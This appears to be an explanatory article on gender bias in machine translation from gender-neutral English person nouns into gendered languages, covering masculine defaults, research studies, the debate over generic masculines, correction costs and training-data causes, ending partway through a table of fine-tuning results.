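# Gender bias in machine translation from gender-neutral English nouns for people

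## Why a gender-neutral English noun forces a choice of gender

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of automatic translation systems to give people a gender that the original text does not support. The gender is usually masculine, but feminine for a few occupations that people associate with women. The problem is acute in translation from English into languages such as Spanish, Italian, French, German or Arabic. Most English person nouns (nouns for people, usually naming an occupation or role, such as "doctor" or "neighbour") apply equally to men and women. Their counterparts in those languages usually have a masculine and a feminine form, and a translation has to contain one of them.

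Two short sentences show how far the choice spreads.

| English | Target | If the person is a man | If the person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor arrived tired | Spanish | El médico llegó cansado | La médica llegó cansada |
| The doctor arrived tired | Italian | Il dottore è arrivato stanco | La dottoressa è arrivata stanca |
| The nurse arrived tired | Spanish | El enfermero llegó cansado | La enfermera llegó cansada |
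| The nurse arrived tired | Italian | L'infermiere è arrivato stanco | L'infermiera è arrivata stanca |

In Spanish, the article, noun and adjective change with gender, but the verb *llegó* does not. In Italian, a fourth word also changes, the participle *arrivato* or *arrivata*. The Italian article before "nurse" is shortened to *l'* for both genders, so the first sign of gender is the last letter of the noun. All eight translations are good, but a translator would have to reword the sentence to leave the person's gender unspecified, as English does.

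Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never reveals the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, but translators into five languages with grammatical gender made the cook either a man or a woman, as Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues recount in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021).

### How languages mark a person's gender

Linguists commonly sort languages into three types. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, mark gender on little beyond family words and forms of address (Finnish *sisko*, "sister", and *veli*, "brother"). One pronoun, Finnish *hän* or Turkish *o*, covers both "he" and "she". English and Danish mark gender mainly on pronouns, with a few surviving noun pairs such as "actor" and "actress". Many authors call these "natural gender" languages, but Savoldi and colleagues prefer "notional gender", to separate grammar from biology. In grammatical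 gender languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun is masculine, feminine or, in some of these languages, neuter. An object's grammatical gender is a convention (the moon is masculine in German, feminine in French and neuter in Greek), but a noun for a person normally follows that person's gender.

The Turkish sentence *O iyi bir arkadaş* can mean either "He is a good friend" or "She is a good friend". The two English sentences differ only in the pronoun, but in Spanish the article, adjective and noun change too, giving *Él es un buen amigo* or *Ella es una buena amiga*.

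Some languages fall between these types. *How to make a difference*, a study of gender-fair language, lists two such groups: languages that combine grammatical gender with the English pattern, such as Norwegian and Dutch, and genderless languages with a few traces of grammatical gender, such as Oriya and Basque. The important distinction for translation from English is whether the target is a gender-marking language, in which nouns for people, and the words that agree with them, usually take a masculine or feminine form.

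Agreement is the rule that articles, adjectives and some verb forms match the noun's grammatical gender. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in English-Italian translations, distinguishes a word's own gender from gender it takes from another word. *Attrice* ("actress") is feminine in any sentence, but the adjective *vecchio* ("old") becomes *vecchia* only when it describes something feminine.

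Even when the target noun has one form for men and women, the translator usually still has to choose a gender, because a neighbouring word such as an article or adjective shows it. The Italian *insegnante* ("teacher") does not change, but an old teacher is either a *vecchio insegnante* or a *vecchia insegnante*. The Spanish *dentista* ("dentist") does not change either, but its article does: *el dentista* for a man, *la dentista* for a woman.

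There are exceptions. Some adjectives, such as the Spanish *feliz* ("happy"), have one form for both genders. Some nouns keep the same grammatical gender whoever they refer to. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax et al., 2019) gives the French examples *la personne* ("the person"), which is always feminine, and *l'individu* ("the individual"), which is always masculine. Other nouns have a feminine form, but it is rare or disparaging.

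Agreement requires words that describe the same person to match in gender, but a translation system can get this wrong. Rescigno and colleagues give an example from TowerLLM, a language model adapted for translation. It translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice", a remark to one person, into Italian with a feminine word for "dry" (*asciutta*) and a masculine word for "nice" (*bravo*).

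### Sentences with and without a gender cue

A gender cue is a word in the source that reveals the gender of the person a noun refers to. In "The doctor arrived tired because she had worked all night", "she" is a cue if it refers to the doctor, and only a feminine translation is then correct. "The doctor arrived tired" has no cue, so the source is gender-ambiguous and the masculine and feminine translations are both acceptable. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) makes the same distinction and adds that information beyond the wording can also determine the gender, such as a tag that identifies the speaker or a preference that the user has set.

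Translation systems can choose the wrong gender even when a pronoun or another word in the English sentence indicates the right one. Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, gave Google Translate the sentence "my husband is a kindergarten teacher", and the Dutch output called the husband a *kleuterjuf*, a word for a woman who teaches small children. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, show two similar errors that ChatGPT made in Italian in September 2025. It translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" with the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer referred to as "she" with the masculine *il contadino*.

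With an ambiguous source there is no such mistake to point to. Rescigno and colleagues accordingly keep two tallies. They count an error when the source reveals one gender and the translation has the other, and a bias when the source leaves the gender open and the translation fixes it. In their test on English sentences from TED talks, TowerLLM turned a woman into a man 8 times and never the reverse. It made people of unstated gender masculine 215 times and feminine 35 times. Each of those 250 choices, taken singly, is acceptable Italian, and only the total is lopsided. (Grammatical tradition also permits the masculine for a person of unknown gender, which complicates any verdict on such totals.)

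*A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The professor helped the kid". If each person is either masculine or feminine, this sentence has four acceptable Spanish translations, and a sentence with *n* such people has 2ⁿ. Translations of a sentence that differ only in the gender given to the people in it are called gender alternatives.

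Whether a source is ambiguous also depends on how much of it the system receives. A paragraph may introduce a surgeon as "Maria's mother" and mention only "the surgeon" three sentences later. A reader still knows the surgeon is a woman, but a system that translates one sentence at a time doesn't have that cue. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, 118 work with single sentences. Personal names are a borderline case. The *ConGA* guidelines don't count a name as a gender cue unless it belongs to a well-known public figure whose gender an annotator can verify, because naming customs vary and a name may not match the pronouns a person uses.

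### How a neural system arrives at one translation

A neural translation model is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, its parameters, come from training on text. Given a source sentence *x*, it assigns a probability *p(y|x)* to each possible translation *y*. It does so piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the source and on the tokens before it:

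$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the translation and *y_t* is the token in position *t*.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model translating "The doctor arrived tired" into Spanish gives the article *El* a probability of 0.80 as the first word and *La* 0.15. After *El*, it gives *médico* 0.70; after *La*, it gives *médica* 0.60. In both sentences, the verb and the matching adjective get 0.90 each. The masculine sentence then has a probability of 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.90, about 0.45, and the feminine one 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.90, about 0.07. Other wordings, such as *El doctor llegó cansado*, account for the remaining probability.

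Nearly all of the difference comes from the article. After *La*, a competent model gives *médico* and *cansado* very low probabilities because Spanish text almost never continues that way, so the first gendered token sets the gender for the rest of the sentence. Manna and colleagues therefore include the article when they look for the point where an Italian translation acquires its gender. *L'infermiere* and *l'infermiera* have the same article, so the gender is set later, by the noun's ending.

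This procedure doesn't require a separate step for choosing the doctor's gender. Any preference for one gender is spread over the probabilities of ordinary words, and one could measure it by adding up *p(y|x)* over all the masculine translations and comparing the sum with that for the feminine ones. If the source contains a cue such as "she", nearly all the probability should move to the feminine translations. Without a cue, no fact about the doctor determines the right proportion, and the model's proportion reflects its training.

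Decoding turns the model's probabilities into a translation, either by searching for a highly probable sentence or by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. A service that shows one result per sentence (single-output translation) then has to display one gender, however the model divided its probability between genders.

Machine translation widely uses two model designs, encoder-decoder and decoder-only. Dedicated translation systems have mostly been encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the whole source sentence and represents each word using the words on both sides of it as context, and the decoder uses these representations to write the translation. Developers train these models on many sentences paired with their translations, known as parallel text. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are mostly decoder-only. They process a single sequence from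 left to right, starting with an instruction and the source sentence and continuing with the translation. Manna and colleagues, for instance, simply asked their models to translate the following text from English into Italian. Most of the training text for general models is not parallel, and many of them learn to follow translation requests only later, during instruction tuning, when developers train them on examples of requests and good answers.

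Both designs generate the translation one word at a time, so they determine the doctor's gender in the same way. Manna and colleagues compared three decoder-only models with three encoder-decoder models and found that the decoder-only models were not generally more accurate on gender. They tested small open models, the newest from 2024, so the result may not apply to the largest current ones.

### Early observations and the 2018 Google Translate study

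Complaints about gender in automatic translation are older than neural systems. In a column in *Nature*, the historian of science Londa Schiebinger (2014) described running an interview with her from the Spanish press through Google Translate, which repeatedly referred to her as "he". She thought this happened because "he" was more common on the web. At a workshop she had organised at Harvard in 2012, specialists from Google and elsewhere said "We can fix that!" after listening to the problem for about 20 minutes.

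Her case combined both of the situations above. Savoldi and colleagues note that the full interview included several references to her being a woman. But Spanish often omits the subject pronoun, so a system translating sentence by sentence had to supply an English pronoun with no cue to her gender. A system's tendency to use the masculine when the source gives no gender has become known as the "masculine default".

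Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, measured that tendency on a large scale. They took 1,019 occupations from US Bureau of Labor Statistics tables and put each into a template meaning "he/she is a ..." in 12 languages that leave the gender open in such a sentence, including Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian, Malay, Japanese and Yoruba. They then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns. Unlike in "The doctor arrived tired", the translation was into English, so the noun stayed neutral and the gender appeared in the pronoun.

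Averaged over occupations and languages, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one; in the remainder the researchers could not extract a pronoun. About five in six of the gendered pronouns were therefore male. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 71.6% of all translations were male and 4.2% female, compared with 49.6% and 23.3% in healthcare. Translations of healthcare jobs from Finnish and Hungarian had more female pronouns than male. This pattern indicates a stereotyped choice, in which a gender is chosen because the occupation is associated with men or with women, on top of the masculine default. The male share also varied widely by source language. It was 88.4% for Malay and 5.5% for Basque, from which most translations were neutral.

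Many of these jobs do employ more men, but employment alone cannot account for the result. Prates and colleagues found that women made up 35.9% of the workforce in the average occupation, three times the share of female pronouns. The comparison is rough, since it sets American employment figures beside a dozen languages spoken mostly elsewhere and counts job titles rather than workers (264 of the 1,019 are in production). The study also reports no correlation between women's share of a job and the share of female pronouns, although its averages suggest a loose one. Architecture and engineering, with 16.2% women, got 2.3% female pronouns, and education, with 73.0% women, got 23.5%. Office work does not fit this pattern, with 72.2% women and only 11.0% female pronouns.

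Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, partly addressed the weakness. They studied translation from Hungarian only, using employment figures from the source-language and target-language countries and a Hungarian survey of which jobs people regard as feminine or masculine. They found bias against both genders, but far more often against women.

Google announced gender-specific translations in December 2018. Johnson (2018) acknowledged in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* that the service had historically translated the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as masculine. The change did not cover every language. In February 2025, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues entered two Finnish sentences, both beginning with *hän*, into Google Translate and DeepL. Both services returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

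These results do not transfer directly to English sources. English has a singular "they", so a system translating from Finnish into English can leave the gender open by changing one word, as Prates and colleagues argued it should. Spanish and Italian have no equally easy substitute for gendered nouns like the Spanish *el médico* and *la médica*. Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in English sentences about occupations, then used their three decoder-only models to translate the sentences into Italian. Where the Italian noun showed a gender, it was masculine in 75% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

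## When a gendered translation counts as biased

If an English sentence does not reveal an actor's gender, *l'acteur* and *l'actrice* are both correct French translations of "the actor". *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to argue that bias in ambiguous cases shows up only as a pattern across many sentences.

Sometimes two translations are enough to suggest bias. Vanmassenhove gives the example of systems that translate "you are beautiful" into French as *tu es belle*, said to a woman, and "you are smart" as *tu es intelligent*, said to a man. Each translation is good French, but together they follow the stereotype that associates women with beauty and men with intelligence.

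### What to compare a pattern with

Suppose a system translates "doctor" with a masculine form in 80 of 100 cases. Whether that is biased depends on the standard of comparison, and researchers disagree about which to use. They have used an equal split between the genders, the real share of women in the occupation, the conventions of the target language, and a translation that leaves the gender open.

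The case for an equal split is that the source gives no reason to prefer either gender. This standard also needs no data about jobs, so it is the same in every country. It has to apply to each occupation separately, though, because a system that made every doctor a man and every nurse a woman could still produce equal totals. Farkas and Németh reject this standard, arguing that most occupations are not evenly split, so a departure from 50:50 may only reflect society. They define bias as an amplification of existing segregation, and compare Google Translate with an imaginary "optimal" translator that follows the real distribution of men and women.

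Their approach raises the question of whose distribution to use. For Hungarian-English translation, Farkas and Németh saw reasons to use both American and Hungarian figures. Google first trained its system on documents from the United Nations and the European Parliament, probably written mostly in English, which supports using American figures. It later added data from users, which supports using Hungarian ones. Their survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults provided a third benchmark, since texts reflect what people think about an occupation as well as who works in it. The choice is even harder for English-Spanish translation, because people in dozens of countries write in one language or the other, and the person described may work somewhere else.

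A system that gives only one answer also has no clear way to follow the real distribution. If 30% of the doctors mentioned in ambiguous sentences are women, a system that always uses the masculine gets the gender wrong 30% of the time. One that picks genders at random in the real proportions is wrong 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and one that tosses a coin is wrong 50% of the time. Matching the real proportions therefore makes the system less accurate than translating every ambiguous doctor as a man, which is the most accurate policy. Farkas and Németh's optimal translator follows the majority, so an occupation with slightly more men than women always gets "he".

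Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, offer a useful distinction for this disagreement. A system is descriptively accurate if it represents things as they are, and normatively correct if it represents them as they ought to be. When the two conflict, they think either choice has drawbacks, because leaving a bias in place can spread it, while removing it can hide evidence of a real inequality. One of their examples is an image search for "CEO" at a time when women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Showing more women might do some good, but it would also make the shortage of female CEOs harder to see.

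Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues apply the distinction to translation. They judge normative correctness against equal shares and what they call "predictive accuracy" against labour statistics, and their metric can measure the distance from either. This changes the original idea somewhat, because Deery and Bailey count a language model as descriptively accurate when it reflects how people use words, and people may write about nurses as women more often than employment figures justify.

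The dilemma seems less severe for ambiguous sentences than for image search. Hardly anyone reads a translated sentence about one doctor to learn how many doctors are women, so choosing a different gender would conceal very little. Deery and Bailey think bias in translation can be corrected only to a limited extent, because the output has to be faithful to the source. But this limit matters most when the source itself is sexist. When the source gives no gender, both choices are faithful, and Deery and Bailey accept either pronoun for the Turkish sentence about a doctor.

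Keeping the gender open is the only one of the four standards that adds nothing to the source. Rescigno and colleagues applied it by counting as bias every gender that TowerLLM supplied without a cue. The main objection is that gender-neutral wording is often awkward or impossible in the target language. When Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested translation into Greek and French, systems preserved the ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases on average.

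### The case for the masculine default

The remaining standard is the target language's own convention, which is the best defence of a system that writes *el médico*. In French, Spanish and German, the traditional rule, known as the masculine generic, is to use the masculine for a mixed group or for a person of unknown gender. On this view the masculine is the "unmarked" form, a default that need not imply a man, while the feminine always refers to a woman. Grevisse and Goosse, in their French grammar, call the generic use "neutral". *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009) recounts that the Académie française, which issues recommendations on French usage, declared in 2002 that writing both the masculine and the feminine forms was "useless" and disrupted reading. The Real Academia Española, its Spanish counterpart, also defends the traditional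 usage.

Human translators also use the masculine generically in Spanish. A translator can translate "the patient should consult a doctor" in a leaflet using *un médico* without having a particular man in mind, and few clients would call this an error. A standard that requires masculine and feminine forms equally often would penalise a system for the same choice.

The defence works only if readers understand the masculine this way. If *un médico* makes them think of a man, the translation has specified a gender that the source did not, even if the grammar is correct. Psychologists have tested this many times.

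In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008) gave university students pairs of sentences in French, German or English. The first sentence mentioned a group, such as spies coming out of a meeting room, and the second mentioned one or more women or men in the group. The students decided whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first. The study used 36 nouns for the groups: 12 that people associate with men, 12 that they associate with women, and 12 neutral ones, such as neighbours. The French and German nouns were all in the masculine plural.

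English readers followed the stereotypes, more readily accepting women as beauticians and men as engineers. French and German readers accepted men more often than women for all three kinds of noun. They were also slower to accept women, even as dressmakers and beauticians, according to The Psychologist.

In another French experiment, participants had to say whether a relative, such as a brother or sister, could belong to a group such as *musiciens* ("musicians", masculine plural). They said yes 95% of the time for male relatives and 59% for female ones, according to Gygax, Sato and colleagues (2020), in *The masculine form in grammatically gendered languages and its multiple interpretations*. In a follow-up, the researchers reminded participants halfway through that the masculine can include women. Acceptance of female relatives rose from 58% to 95%, but participants still took longer to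 accept them than male ones. French speakers evidently know the rule, but the male meaning comes to mind more easily.

In *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?* (2025), a more recent study in Spanish, 837 participants read a description of candidates for a job at a law firm and then chose one of four photographs, two of women and two of men. When the text used masculine forms, about 27% of the men and 42% of the women chose a woman, though the women's figure was not reliably different from half. The figures were 47% and 60% when the text used words such as *personas* ("people"), 53% and 61% when it named both genders, and 64% and 67% when it used the new ending *-e*, as in *les candidates*. The wording therefore mattered a good deal, although every version described the same kind of applicant.

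### Replies to the experiments

Stereotypes, rather than grammar, could explain why readers associate pilots with men, but they don't explain why French and German readers favoured men among beauticians. A critic of inclusive German points out in Worldcrunch's *A Cold German Takedown of Gender Inclusive Language* that speakers of Turkish, Hungarian and Japanese also associate pilots and soldiers mainly with men, although their languages have no grammatical gender. The result also can't come only from differences between the people tested, because in an experiment described in the 2020 review, French-English bilinguals followed stereotypes when they read in English and favoured men when they read in French.

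The same critic argues that the effects are often small. In one study, naming both genders raised the proportion of participants who thought of women from 20% to 30%, and a test with schoolchildren found almost no effect. Some studies have found no male bias, including two listed in *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*. A 2005 survey of 266 Spanish students also suggested that the masculine plural no longer had the strong male bias seen ten years earlier. But the students filled in the survey at home, where they had time to think about the rule.

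Many of the older experiments were also too small to be reliable. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore repeated a well-known German study, which had only 90 participants, with 2,697 people in twelve laboratories. Participants named celebrities in categories such as politicians and singers, and they named more women when the question used gender-inclusive forms than when it used the masculine or a neutral wording. This confirms the effect, but the main comparison grouped the neutral wording with the masculine. The result therefore shows that mentioning women brings more women to mind, but it is weaker evidence that the masculine excludes them.

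Most of these experiments used plural nouns, but translation systems often have to translate singular ones, which probably weakens the defence. The 2020 review notes that people seldom intend a masculine singular generically, and small Spanish experiments in the 1990s found that readers took masculine singular nouns to refer to men. Readers can easily take *un médico* in a leaflet generically, but "The doctor arrived tired" is about a particular person, and a Spanish reader of *El médico llegó cansado* will most likely picture a man.

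### Why the convention does not explain a feminine nurse

Even if every reader understood the masculine as generic, the defence would cover only systems that use it consistently. Such a system would use the masculine for everyone of unknown gender, including nurses and secretaries. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues gave Google Translate an English sentence in which six people of unspecified gender enter a bar. The Greek translation made the doctor, the CEO and the plumber masculine, and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner feminine. Consistent use of the generic masculine would have made all six masculine.

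A Greek or French reader who meets a feminine noun for one person will conclude that the person is a woman, information that isn't in the English. Defending the feminine as the usual word for a nurse doesn't make it generic. That defense also replaces the convention with a different standard, descriptive accuracy about how people write.

Mixing masculine and feminine nouns may even make readers less likely to take the masculine ones as including women. In the *musiciens* experiment, acceptance of female relatives in masculine groups fell from 59% to 48% when feminine nouns were added to the list. Participants seem to have reasoned that if women had their own form, the masculine was for men. Readers of the Greek translation are in a similar position, since it has three feminine nouns beside three masculine ones.

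### What corrections cost users

For many users, the debate over generics doesn't matter. A woman who translates her own biography into Italian needs feminine forms throughout, so a masculine default leaves her more to correct than a man would have. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What the Harm?* by having 88 people correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. All were professional translators except 14 Italian high-school students. The sentences came in sets of 250, taken from Wikipedia biographies or TED talks. Participants had to fix essential errors and make references to the person either feminine or masculine. Each participant worked on both genders but never corrected the same output twice.

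| Source sentences | Target language | Editors | Total time, feminine | Total time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a gender cue | Italian | Professionals | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Ambiguous, about the speaker | Italian | Professionals | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Ambiguous, from biographies | Italian | Professionals | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
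| Ambiguous, from biographies | Spanish | Professionals | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| Ambiguous, from biographies | German | Professionals | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Ambiguous, from biographies | Italian | Students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took a little over twice as long as the masculine ones and needed about three times as much editing. The gap was smallest when the English contained a cue, but the feminine versions still took 36% longer. The students' results may be the clearest measure of the gender problem, because the students corrected almost only gendered words. The professionals also improved other parts of the translations, which added work to both versions.

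Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a customer would pay a translator to make these corrections. If the price rises with the amount of editing, the three Italian sets that professionals edited would cost €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine. With a fixed price per word, the customer would pay the same for both and the translator would do the extra work unpaid. The 14% difference in price is sensitive to the payment scheme, because the higher rate starts at 10 edits per 100 words and the feminine versions averaged just above that, at 10.92. The differences in time and editing don't depend on the payment scheme.

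All the sentences in the study required a choice of gender, so the gap would be smaller in a text that rarely mentions people. But the participants knew which gender to produce and could read the target language well, whereas a user who doesn't know Italian may not notice that a translation refers to her as a man.

The usual automatic scores gave little indication of this extra work. The researchers used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The gap between a sentence's feminine and masculine BLEU scores correlated only weakly with the gap in editing (−0.19) or in time (−0.18).

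## What training text teaches about a noun's gender

The masculine forms that those participants had to correct largely reflect the system's training text. The translators of that text had to choose a gender for each doctor and nurse. From their choices, the model learns a prior gender preference, which is a tendency to give a noun one gender before any gender cue affects the translation.

### From counts to probabilities

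During training, the model receives an English sentence and assigns a probability to each token of the human translation. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make those tokens more probable. It measures error with the loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to those tokens. If the translator wrote *médica*, the loss uses only the probability of *médica*, even when the English equally allows *médico*.

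Suppose that 1,000 training sentences mention a doctor without revealing the gender, and that the translators wrote *médico* in 900 of them and *médica* in 100. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats the choice of gender as a single step.) If the model gives the masculine a probability of *q* in all these sentences, the loss is

$$L(q) = -900 \ln q - 100 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.9, where its slope, −900/*q* + 100/(1 − *q*), is zero. The loss there is 325, compared with 693 for an even split, *q* = 0.5. Raising *q* to 0.99 increases the loss to 470, because each of the 100 feminine translations then adds twice as much to the loss as it does at 0.9. In general, the best *q* is the masculine share of the human translations.

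The training objective therefore pushes the model to reproduce the proportion in the text. Decoding can still exaggerate that proportion, since it usually favours the most probable wording. In an experiment Vanmassenhove describes, models translated their own training data. The masculine singular *président*, already the most common form of that French word, became even more common, and the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared from some models' translations.

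The model processes the whole sentence, so it can learn different proportions for different contexts. If 200 of the 1,000 sentences are about maternity wards, and 60 of those have *médica*, the best *q* is 0.70 for the maternity sentences and 0.95 for the other 800. If the training text also includes sentences with "she" and feminine translations, the best *q* for those is close to zero. The same training therefore teaches the model to favor one gender when a sentence has no cue and to follow a cue when there is one. General language models acquire their preferences in a similar way, although instruction tuning may later change them.

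### How unbalanced the text is

The measured imbalance between men and women depends heavily on what researchers count. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019) found that men spoke 67.39% of the sentences in the English-French part of Europarl, a collection of translated debates from the European Parliament.

Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, counted English sentences containing gendered words such as "he" or "woman". Sentences with male words outnumbered those with female words by 2.4 to 1 in 17.5 million English-German pairs and by 1.8 to 1 in 185,000 English-Hebrew pairs from TED talks. In 10 million English-Spanish pairs from the United Nations, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1, but much of that balance came from phrases such as "violence against women", which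 teach a model nothing about female doctors. In a test with about equal numbers of men and women, the Spanish system trained on this text used masculine forms for people more than six times as often as feminine ones.

Counts of occupation nouns are more relevant and far more lopsided. For *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023), Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues asked native speakers for the masculine and feminine forms of 40 occupations, then searched for those forms in about a million sentence pairs per language. The German text had 1,351 feminine forms and nearly ten times as many masculine ones. Inclusive forms ending in *\*in*, such as *Mechaniker\*in*, occurred seven times.

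### Three reasons for the imbalance

The simplest reason is that more of the text people write and translate is by and about men. When a male politician says "I am happy", the French translation uses the masculine *heureux*, which makes the feminine *heureuse* relatively rarer in the training text.

Masculine generics increase the count of masculine nouns even when they don't refer specifically to men. In the invented example, 600 of the 900 cases of *médico* might refer to men and 300 to doctors in general, but all 900 count equally in the loss. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence of the size of this effect. The researchers counted nouns such as "woman" and "father" in FLORES, a set of English sentences translated into about 200 languages. In English, feminine nouns made up 0.121% of all words and masculine nouns 0.065%. Across the languages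 studied, the feminine average was almost the same, at 0.128%, but the masculine average was more than twice as high as in English, at 0.144%. The translations describe the same people as the English, so the increase can't come from additional men. Many of the extra masculine words are probably like the Spanish *abuelos*, which means both "grandfathers" and "grandparents" and which the researchers counted as both masculine and unspecified. FLORES is a test set, but translators working on training text follow the same conventions.

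These two reasons make a masculine translation more likely for every noun. A third reason, the links in the text between particular occupations and a gender, is needed to explain why "nurse" becomes feminine. Eluz and colleagues found that forms that go against the stereotype, such as a feminine "mechanic", were rarer in the text than those that fit it. The three reasons call for different remedies. For example, adding biographies of women would help with the first but would leave the masculine generics in place.

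Stereotyped links seem to be the weakest of the three, at least in the output. When *Building Bridges* (2024) had translation systems translate single English nouns into German, 93% to 96% of the results were masculine. Only 2% to 4% were feminine, usually for jobs such as "kindergarten teacher" and "secretary". *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which also leaves the gender of most occupations open. GPT-5's choices of gender in Spanish correlated moderately (a little above 0.4) with the real share of women in each job. Yet the models over-used the masculine most consistently for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women in the Basque labour market. Nurse was the only occupation that several models regularly made feminine.

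### Learning more than word counts

A real model shares its parameters among thousands of nouns, so it doesn't keep a separate tally for each one. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied what it learns instead, using systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. These systems had trained only on a public collection of translated talks, so the researchers could count both forms of each word describing the speaker, such as the Italian *diventato* and *diventata* ("become"). On average, 68% to 71% of the occurrences were masculine.

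The researchers then replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had no information about the English. In one system, the decoder amplified the training text's masculine skew, giving the masculine form an average share of 74% to 81%. In systems of another design, the share was 63% to 64%, lower than in the training text.

Conti and colleagues conclude that models learn a broad masculine pattern rather than the proportion of masculine to feminine forms for each word. Their main evidence is that the full systems often chose the form that was rarer in training. In Italian, 140 of the 152 feminine words that the first system produced were rarer in training than their masculine forms. But the full systems also received the speaker's voice, which can indicate gender, so they may have learned each word's proportions and overridden them when a woman spoke.

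Eluz and colleagues found that translation was more accurate for forms that were more frequent in training. They also tested whether feminine forms might be harder to produce because models split them into more tokens, as these forms tend to be rarer and longer. After accounting for frequency, they found no significant link between the number of tokens and accuracy, though with only 40 occupations they could have missed a small effect.

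### Facts that sentence-by-sentence training hides

Translators normally read a whole document, but most training procedures split it into single sentences. Suppose a story reads "Dr Ruiz picked up her coat. The doctor was tired." The translator knows that Dr Ruiz is a woman and writes *La médica estaba cansada*. After the split, the second English sentence doesn't show the doctor's gender, so the model is trained on a feminine translation without the context that explains it. The translator's choice, which was specific to Dr Ruiz, then counts as evidence for translating "doctor" as *médica* in general.

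Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that a trained system that translates one sentence at a time defaults to the statistically most likely form. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (2024) tested models that were also given neighbouring sentences when translating from English into German and French. These models produced significantly more feminine forms, but accuracy for women improved more in occupations stereotyped as feminine than in those stereotyped as masculine, so the gap between the two grew.

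### Fine-tuning on a small balanced set

Most of the imbalance is in the text, so an obvious remedy is to balance the text. This is difficult with millions of sentences, because swapping "he" for "she" in English also requires changing every agreeing word in the translation. Saunders and Byrne tried a rough version in which they swapped the gendered words in the English sentences, had their existing model translate the swapped sentences, and then trained the model further on the original and swapped sentences together.

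Their much smaller alternative used 194 occupations, with two sentences for each, following the pattern "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated these 388 sentences by machine, corrected the translations by hand, and used them to fine-tune the finished model, that is, to train it further, for a few minutes.

They measured the result on WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 English sentences, nearly all of which contain a pronoun that reveals one person's gender. In "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty", for example, the developer is a woman. Accuracy is the percentage of these people whom the system gives the right gender, and a system that always used the masculine would score just under 50%. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the BLEU score for ordinary text.

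| Model | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 / 42.7 | 49.6 / 27.8 | 51.3 / 23.8 |
| Large set with swapped genders | 64.0 / 42.5 | 52.8 / 27.7 | 48.3 / 23.8 |
| 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3 / 40.8 | 68.6 / 26.7 | 65.7 / 22.9 |
| 388 sentences, trained fully | 85.3 / 36.5 | 72.4 / 25.3 | 72.6 / 22.5 |
| 388 sentences, with a penalty on change | 74.2 / 42.2 | 67.8 / 27.2 | 65.2 / 23.3 |
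| Original translation, gender chosen by the fully trained model | 81.7 / 42.5 | 68.4 / 27.7 | 63.8 / 23.6 |

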